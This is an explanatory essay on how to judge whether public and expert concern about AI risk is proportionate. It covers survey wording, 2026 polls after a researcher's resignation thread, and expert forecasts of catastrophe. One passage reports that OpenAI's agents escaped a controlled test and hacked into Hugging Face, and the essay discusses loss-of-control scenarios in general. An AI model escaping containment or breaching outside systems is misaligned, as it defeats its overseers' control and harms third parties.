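# How to judge whether public and expert concern about AI risk is proportionate

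## What concern about AI risk is, and what it should be in proportion to

Concern about AI risk is what people believe, feel and demand about the harm artificial intelligence might do, from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation thread put the risk of human extinction on front pages. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, by the end of that month, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

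In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* dismissed talk of an AI doomsday as fearmongering. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied that dismissing a danger of this size was close to reckless. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether concern is excessive, because "concern" has several meanings and "proportionate" is meaningless without a standard. Here, proportionate concern means concern that fits a stated standard, such as the size of the risk or the good that a response can do.

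### Five things called concern

Survey researchers have already met this problem with climate change. Kenny, Geese and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 315 questionnaires from around the world in *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys*. They concluded that climate opinion is an umbrella term, and that treating different questions as interchangeable can make findings look contradictory. Their framework distinguishes between belief that climate change is happening, worry about it, its rank among other problems, and support for policies.

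Concern about AI divides in much the same way. Ruth, an invented person, keeps the books for a building firm and has read a little about AI.

| Sense of concern | What it means | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability | How likely she thinks the harm is | Puts human extinction from AI this century at 5% |
| Worry | What she feels about it | No fear; sleeps well |
| Salience | How high it ranks among the things she thinks about or votes on | Well below rent and her mother's care |
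| Policy demand | What she wants governments to do | Strict rules for the most powerful systems, even if progress slows |
| Spending | The money, time or convenience she gives up | Nothing |

A person can be unworried about AI and still want it regulated, just as someone can be unafraid of house fires and still want builders to follow the fire code. A pollster would count this person as calm if the question is whether AI worries them, but as alarmed if the question is about regulation.

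Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, describes estimating a risk as an intellectual judgment and worry as an emotional reaction. His data showed only a weak correlation between the two, even when both questions concerned the same hazard. A poll on the size of a risk therefore measures something different from a poll on worry. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported risk estimates, with about two-thirds of respondents seeing a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported worry, finding that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The CBS respondents also wanted development slowed but not stopped, a preference that can't be inferred from risk estimates or worry.

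Psychologists disagree about how closely demand for policy follows perceived risk. Sjöberg concluded from later studies that people rate a risk mostly by its probability but demand protection mostly by how bad the harm would be. Slovic (1999), in *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?*, objected that an extensive literature shows both probability and severity shaping protective behaviour. Ruth fits either account, since a low probability of a terrible outcome can produce a firm demand for rules.

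*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, contrary to the researchers' preregistered expectation. One explanation it offers is that some respondents worry about AI because they think it is powerful, and would not want to leave it to rival states. High risk perception therefore does not necessarily indicate a wish for less AI.

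Salience is also hard to measure. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, and the answer depends on what else is going on. Good Authority, a political science site, explains that a recession can push immigration down the list even if nobody's view of immigration has changed. Jennings and Wlezien compared British answers about the most important "problem" with answers about the most important "issue" and found them very similar. Both sets of answers mostly tracked how badly things were going, and they concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

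The last two rows of the table introduce costs. Kenny and colleagues report that support for climate policy falls once the question mentions what the policy would cost, especially what it would cost the respondent. When Quinnipiac asked about safety standards, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent standards even if this slowed development. But the delay would affect the companies first, and the question didn't say what it would cost the respondent. Spending can also mislead, although it seems to be stronger evidence of concern than talk. Kenny and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which 78% of drivers sometimes left the car at home. Of those, 16% did so for the environment and 48% for the exercise. Similarly, a company might spend money on safety more for legal reasons than out of concern about AI risk.

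### The risks the word covers

"AI risk" is as much of an umbrella as "concern". The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. For judging concern a slightly different division is more useful:

- **Misuse by people:** scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons.
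- **Loss of control:** AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.
- **Job loss:** automation that cuts employment or wages. Economists disagree about how large the effect will be.
- **Present harms:** biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation that people suffer now.
- **Extinction:** an outcome which could follow from misuse (an engineered pandemic, say) or from loss of control. *Existential risk* is slightly wider, and takes in any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

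These kinds of risk overlap, since a deepfake scam is both misuse and a present harm, but people tell them apart. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, some about immediate harms, and some about benefits, while a control group read none. Answers about existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters. In the largest experiment, participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but about equal in impact if they occurred. Headlines about catastrophe raised the belief that AI could cause one, with no consistent drop in concern about immediate harms. One experiment hinted that people thought immediate harms would be less serious after reading these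 headlines, but the larger experiment that followed did not reproduce this. So more concern about extinction need not mean less concern about other risks, though the surveys tested this over only a few minutes.

Concern about different AI risks should be judged separately because errors can cancel out. A public that overrated extinction and underrated AI-assisted cyberattacks might look well calibrated on a question about "AI" in general. Quinnipiac's respondents distinguished between risks when asked, with 52% more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

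Different risks also call for different kinds of argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On extinction and jobs, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks control is impossible in the long run, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Disputes about AI companions were much more about values and definitions. One guest accepted that AI companions had reduced measured loneliness but said this was the wrong benefit to measure. Podcast guests are an unusual sample of experts, but the distinction applies more widely. Evidence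 can in principle show that someone's fear of extinction is too high, but people need to agree on what harm AI companions do before evidence can show that someone is too upset about them.

### What concern could be in proportion to

**The probability of harm** is the simplest standard. By this measure, Ruth's 5% is right if the chance really is about 5%. The standard works for little besides her estimate, because it ignores severity. She is far more likely to catch a cold this winter than to die in an AI catastrophe, but that doesn't mean colds need stricter laws than AI.

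**Expected harm** fixes this by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. About eight billion people are alive, so a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, before counting any future generations. A danger certain to kill one million people is twenty times as probable, but its expected harm is 400 times smaller. Even if Ruth's estimate is a hundred times too high, four million expected deaths remain. The international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises ranking risks by expected harm and allocating effort in proportion to it.

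Price makes the same point with the slogan "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that a large enough imagined harm would then justify any precaution, however silly the story behind it. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are very far from tiny. His reply is only as good as those estimates, which he concedes are rough and contested, as estimates often are in risk management.

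Concern can also be judged against **the good that a response would do**. This standard can change the order of priorities, because expected harm doesn't account for whether anyone can reduce it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, in which 272 experts answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. They estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses), both if the world carries on as usual and if it makes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

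The average fell from 18% to 11% for AI-driven concentration of power, and from 16.6% to about 7% for competitive racing between developers or states. On these figures, concentration of power is the more likely catastrophe, but effort against racing reduces risk more. The margins of error on the business-as-usual figures overlap heavily, and different experts may have imagined different policies, so the reversal is better treated as an illustration than as a finding. It shows how someone could correctly rank two risks by size but misjudge where concern would help more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is asking this type of question when he writes of an "optimal level of concern".

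A fourth standard is **the attention that comparable dangers get**. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, compared this risk with other AI harms and concluded that the more urgent ones should come first while resources are short. The result therefore depends largely on which dangers are chosen for comparison. The standard also assumes that those dangers get the right amount of attention. If governments neglect pandemics, giving AI equal attention would mean neglecting AI too.

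The last of the five is **the evidence available at the time**, a rule about which facts may count. It combines with any of the other four. Under this rule, Ruth's view is judged only by what she could have known when she formed it. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which Price recounts, shows why this matters. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals on the booster rockets fail, and argued for hours on the day before launch that it was too dangerous to fly. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. The warning would have been just as reasonable if the seals had held. NASA engineers put the general risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches. If they were right, someone who judged by outcomes would have taken about 99 launches in 100 as proof that they were wrong. Someone who feared the *Challenger* launch because of a bad dream would have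 been right about the disaster but still unreasonable.

The Brookings commentary is harder to judge. In July 2025 it found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research at even a technician's level. AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so the statement looks wrong in hindsight, but that alone does not make it a poor judgment at the time. The commentary could cite a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. It also acknowledged an industry consensus that such systems were only years away. A fair verdict depends on whether it weighed those two bodies of opinion sensibly in July 2025.

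We cannot use outcomes to judge whether concern about extinction is proportionate. Nobody would be left to make that judgment after an extinction, and if none occurs, the survivors cannot easily tell whether the risk was low, they were lucky, or precautions protected them.

### False alarms and missed alarms

People must therefore act, or decline to act, before they know whether the danger is real. Two of the four possible results are errors.

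| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **People acted** | Justified alarm | False alarm |
| **People did not act** | Missed alarm | Justified calm |

"Real" has to mean that the danger would have done harm if nobody had acted. Otherwise every warning that led to a successful precaution would count as a false alarm, because the harm never happened.

No one can eliminate both false alarms and missed dangers, so sensible institutions choose which error to tolerate. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, contrasts hospitals with courts. An emergency room admits many people with harmless chest pain so that it misses very few heart attacks, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts very few innocent ones. A high rate of false alarms therefore does not prove that the people raising them are unreasonable. A sound policy may produce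 many false alarms when missing a real danger would do far more harm. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the choice for AI as an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### Why the public and the experts need separate verdicts

Ruth's 5% matches the median answer in a survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite. Suppose she got it from a newspaper. She can't check the technical case herself, and one of Price's rules for dealing with novel risks is to listen to people who know the field. If the researchers were careless, her belief was still reasonable for someone in her position, and the fault is theirs. Conversely, experts may read the evidence soundly while the public hears a garbled version.

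The two groups also have different roles. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but as minimally or moderately responsible for addressing most of them. It assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Citizens mostly act on their concern by voting or demanding rules, and a rough sense of the danger may be enough for that. People who decide whether to release a model or where to set a safety threshold need much more precise estimates, and an error of the same size does more damage.

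Experts also don't have a single level of concern to compare with the public's. When Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24, but it ranked twentieth by rated severity. Part of the gap may arise because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their top concerns from the whole list. The researchers also suggest that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale did not capture. An expert's probability estimate and a citizen's worry therefore reflect different senses of concern, and they could differ even if both groups saw the danger in the same way.

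## How worried the public is, and what polls can show

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of training a language model. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his thread, in which he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and of "gambling with our lives".

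Colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (making sure it does what people intend). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted in support, and the safety researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that Hubinger's estimate was his own, not the company's. He considered the risk from current models low and was worried about a superintelligence emerging from AI that repeatedly improves itself.

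Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the thread at over 110 million views by 9 September, and Forlini's count a day later was over 150 million. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. A view only means the post appeared on a screen, so these numbers measure reach, not agreement.

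The coverage was partly planned. Lambert (2026) writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and that he gave interviews to other outlets the same day. Lambert doubts that anyone involved expected the result. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain was calling for an international treaty on superintelligence. Some of the reaction was hostile. Forlini complained that the thread named no specific failures and proposed no remedy. Lambert thought Coxon was sincere but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, unlike AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological threats. Axios reported that other people suspected Anthropic of marketing through fear, because the company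 was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

The public was already uneasy about AI. Over the summer OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for pacing development. Lichtenberg adds that opinion on data centres had shifted in February and March from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Polls taken after 8 September reflect all of these developments, so they cannot isolate the effect of one thread.

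Those polls came quickly. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported one of the first headline figures. Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults for Reuters from 17 to 20 September, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Quinnipiac's poll followed on 30 September. On 8 October, the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a survey with the research centre NORC, in which 27% called the pace about right and 8% too slow.

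### What the random samples found

The polls that use probability samples deserve more trust than those that use opt-in panels. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from the whole population. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, and the people who do may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting by age or education can't correct. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to its random panel, 3% did.

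The bias could affect AI polls too. In a late 2024 YouGov survey described by MarketingProfs, 36% of adults were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. A panel that attracted too many technology enthusiasts might therefore overstate the public's concern.

Roser kept only polls that used probability samples and found five recent American ones. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June for *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Gallup (2026) surveyed 3,270 with Bentley University from 4 to 11 May. Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 randomly selected people from 19 to 23 March and repeated its main question in September.

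| Survey (2026) | Choice offered | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | The same | 53% | Not offered | 34% |

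The fourth survey, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. Ipsos conducted the fifth for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, questioning 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. In it, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". Only this survey and Quinnipiac's September poll postdate the thread. In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI, so that finding doesn't depend on one pollster's methods.

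None of the questions in the table is about extinction. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life because of chatbots in schools or electricity bills. The best recent evidence on extinction is Quinnipiac's September question about human survival. The 73% who were concerned consisted of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The same respondents worried more about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents.

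Quinnipiac also asked what American companies should do, offering four options. 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing it down. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, and 55% said good while 13% said bad. A majority favours a slower pace in both polls, but its size depends on the answers offered. Nearly a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample took neither side, and some of them might well have chosen "slow down" from Quinnipiac's list.

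### What moved and what did not

The 73% in Quinnipiac's September poll doesn't show that alarm has surged, because Quinnipiac published no earlier result for the same question alongside it. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a similar poll from May 2023, but Ipsos conducted that one and asked about a threat to civilisation, so the 12-point gap could come from the wording or the method. The 2023 poll does show that most Americans already agreed that AI threatened civilisation more than three years before Coxon resigned.

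To detect a change, a pollster has to ask the same question in the same way before and after. Few did. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare and that most surveys are snapshots. The repeated questions that do exist point to much less movement than the headlines suggested:

- **More harm than good (Quinnipiac):** 55% in March and 53% in late September. Quinnipiac called this "little changed".
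- **Negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos):** 36% in August and 39% in September. This was the highest figure since the question began in March, but September's margin of error was three points, so chance could account for the rise.

Neither question is about extinction, so fear of extinction could have risen sharply without changing the answers to either. Someone who already expected AI to do more harm than good could not give Quinnipiac a more negative answer after reading Coxon's thread, even if it worried them more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll of 18 to 21 September, is evidence that concern is rising. But YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel, and it led with a gap between the parties, with 53% of Democrats calling AI's risks very serious, against 29% of Republicans.

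YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are, "if at all", about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. In 2023, 19% of the 20,810 adults it surveyed were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. That total had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, but YouGov (2025) found it rising again between March and June 2025, well before September 2026.

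The average also obscures a split between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups presumably face the same risk of extinction, so something besides the risk must be driving part of the change, perhaps party politics, different news sources or different trust in the people giving the warnings. Liberals may still have updated on good evidence that conservatives ignored, so the split doesn't show that liberals are the ones in error.

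Pew's series covers a longer period. The share of Americans more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. By August 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it had risen to 52%. It has since been 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52% again. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began the question with a short definition, but that wording cannot explain the rise, which came after December 2022. Pew conducted all its interviews before the thread, so its stable recent results cannot show whether concern changed in September.

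Gallup's results changed over the same years in which the other organisation's stayed stable. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The two polls asked different questions, one about how people feel about AI in daily life and the other about whether it does more harm than good, so anyone describing "the trend" in public concern should say which question they mean.

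Worry about jobs has risen more clearly. In Pew's surveys, the share of respondents who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded a steeper rise on a similar question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. People were much less worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

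The Annenberg centre is well placed to settle what happened in September. It asked the same core questions in two surveys, one in February and March and one in June and July, each using a probability sample. A third wave would provide the before-and-after comparison that is mostly missing.

### How the question shapes the answer

The table above shows a large wording effect. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good, but Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of each, and 52% did. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, so people who leaned slightly one way had to pick a side or decline to answer, as 13% did in its September poll. The negative share in that poll was 14 points higher than in Gallup's, and the positive share was 25 points higher. Other differences between the surveys, such as Quinnipiac's focus on daily life, may have contributed.

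The middle option therefore reduces Americans' apparent enthusiasm about AI more than their apparent worry. It also changes the ratio of negative to positive answers that writers like to quote, which is more than five to one in Pew's poll and about three to two in Quinnipiac's. Without misreporting anything, an advocate who wants the public to seem hostile to AI can cite Pew, and an AI company can cite Quinnipiac.

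Wording matters even more in questions about extinction. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That phrase contains two hedges, and a threat to survival may stop short of extinction. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly answer "somewhat concerned". Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters whether human extinction from AI was likely, and 27% said it was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

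The two samples and dates differ, but it is unsurprising that far more people are concerned about a possibility than consider it likely. Roser restates the 73% as the share who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. This is a fair reading if "a risk" means any chance at all, but the figure doesn't measure how many people expect a catastrophe.

Asking people how worried they are can also make them more worried. A participant in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that YouGov's "how concerned, if at all" wording probably biases the results, as does similar wording from other reputable pollsters. The question brings up a danger that respondents may not have thought about for months and names an emotion they might feel about it. Respondents may also feel careless answering "not at all" to a question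 about human extinction.

Polls also find high levels of concern about other dangers. YouGov (2026) found in July that 72% of Americans were concerned about Pakistan having nuclear weapons and 85% about North Korea having them. In YouGov's 2023 poll on extinction, at least four other possible causes concerned more people than AI did. A high figure for AI looks less remarkable next to these results, and a pollster who asks about only one danger can't tell whether it worries people more than other dangers do.

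A questionnaire can separate these reactions. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults to check and extend YouGov's results. It asked separate questions about worry, the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years, and which existential threats seemed most likely. An answer about the chance of extinction can at least be compared with an estimate of the risk, while an answer like "somewhat concerned" cannot.

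### Where AI ranks when nobody prompts

Every month, Gallup asks Americans what they think is the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting any answers (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that in September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The category for the advancement of computers and technology, which presumably includes most answers about AI, got 1%, and it never rose above that between March and September.

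The 1% may understate concern about AI. Gallup dates the September reading from the first of the month, a week before the thread, so some interviews probably took place too early to reflect it. Someone worried about AI and work might have said "jobs", but only 1% named unemployment or jobs, so adding them all would make little difference. Gallup also asks about the country's problems today, so someone who fears that AI might kill everyone in 2035 might not mention it.

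Closed lists of issues remind people that AI is an option, but they don't greatly increase the share who choose it. In *The Argument*'s poll, 6% of voters placed AI among their top two issues. We can also use this poll to compare the same people's beliefs and priorities, which is more informative than comparing two surveys. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

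One possible explanation is that they didn't really believe it, and said "likely" because the question asked for a view they had never had to act on. They may also have believed it but thought politicians could do nothing about it, or expected it to happen long after the next election. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect in their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. He compares this with abortion, where polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

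A similar puzzle about climate change came up in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion. More than half of the young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, but support for Europe's green parties did not rise to match. Stated belief in a catastrophe is a poor guide to what people will vote on.

The episode does not seem to have pushed AI to the top by the autumn. In October, YouGov published *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). At the end of that month, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. These rankings help test the fear that extinction is crowding out other problems in the public's mind.

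### Concern outside the United States

Most of the polling on the episode is American, and Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked. *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (Ipsos, 2026), which draws on a survey of 32 countries, reports that majorities of Americans expected AI to worsen online disinformation and the job market, a more pessimistic view than in most of the other countries.

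Worry was also growing in Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same week of warnings, which suggests that the rise was not confined to American politics.

Differences between countries in Pew's results don't necessarily show that people in one country are misjudging the risk. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, which varies from country to country. People in a country with weak unemployment insurance have more to fear from automation than people in one with a generous system, so they might be right to be more concerned. Extinction, by contrast, would affect everyone, so if people in two countries gave very different probabilities for it, they couldn't both be right.

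### What a percentage leaves out

Polls can show how worried the public is, as long as each result is reported with the question that was asked. They are good evidence that more Americans feel negative than positive about AI, that a large majority will express concern about human survival when asked, and that very few bring up AI unprompted. They can also show a trend if the same question has been asked more than once. But whether any of these levels of concern is too high depends on how large the risk is, and poll answers aren't independent evidence of that.

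A poll's headline figure reveals little about what a respondent thinks. Ruth, the bookkeeper who puts extinction at 5%, might tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned about human survival and tell Pew that she is equally concerned and excited. She would probably name the cost of living to Gallup. Her views would be the same each time, but she would count as concerned in the first poll, neutral in the second and indifferent in the third.

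If every American thought as she does, Quinnipiac would report that 100% were concerned, and the headline would suggest a country in panic, even though everyone was only mildly concerned. The percentage measures how many people have some concern, but judging whether concern is proportionate requires knowing how much each of them has. If the true chance is about 5%, universal mild concern would be reasonable, and perhaps too mild. If it is one in a million, even the 38% who are very concerned are far too many.

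Trends have the same limitation. Pew's figure was the same in 2023 and 2026, while AI systems became far more capable and autonomous. One reader could call that complacency, since concern didn't grow with the danger. Another could say that the public overreacted to ChatGPT in 2023 and that the same level of concern has only now become warranted. A third might point out that many of the feared harms haven't happened yet. Pew's numbers fit all three accounts, and choosing between them requires an estimate of the risk from a source other than opinion polls.

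## Expert estimates of the risk as a yardstick

Experts are the obvious source of such an estimate. If the people who know most about AI put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, then the public's concern is roughly proportionate when people think and act as if the chance were 5%. This argument assumes that some people are experts on the question, that their estimates are informative about the real risk, and that they agree closely enough to provide a standard.

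It is debatable whether relevant experts even exist. A machine learning researcher knows how AI systems work, but may know little about how governments handle emergencies. Forecasting studies therefore also include superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events over short periods but are mostly not AI specialists. AI specialists and superforecasters often give different answers.

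### What the newest panels estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, respondents answered questions about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

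| Median expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are not estimates of the risk of extinction. The same experts would presumably give extinction a lower probability, since a disaster that killed 10% of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

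The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. The public put it at only 35%, so by this comparison the public is not worried enough.

The public is less optimistic than experts about AI's overall effects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Pew Research Center found a wider gap in 2024, when 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected a positive impact.

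The two results are compatible, because experts expect AI to have a larger impact than the public expects. LEAP asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Someone who expects a larger impact can consistently expect both more benefits and more disasters. Whether the public is more worried than the experts therefore depends on the question asked.

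A third comparison is between the policies that experts and the public favour. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% of the public chose one of those two options. The questions differed, but experts at least do not generally reject the public's wish for a slower pace.

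Expert panels can give very different estimates even when they seem to be asked about similar events. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took extra precautions, with the highest figure, 21.5%, going to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. LEAP's experts, however, gave at most a 25% chance by 2031 to an event that required only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion in damage.

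Several things could explain the gap. The 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be combined. Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harms, such as damage to democracy, and reported means, while LEAP reported medians. They caution that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Even so, a reader who saw only one of the studies would have a very different idea of what experts expect this decade from a reader who saw only the other.

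### The 2023 survey and the 2022 tournament

The most quoted expert figure comes from an October 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Answers varied widely, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

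Other researchers in the survey saw slightly different questions. When the question covered the next 100 years, the mean fell to 14.4%. When it was about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. This is a logical mistake, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. The narrower question probably made the outcome easier to imagine by bringing a particular story to mind. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question.

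Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put more effort into each answer. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in various fields made forecasts about threats to humanity, read one another's arguments and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 soon enough to reward accuracy, so on these questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

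| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
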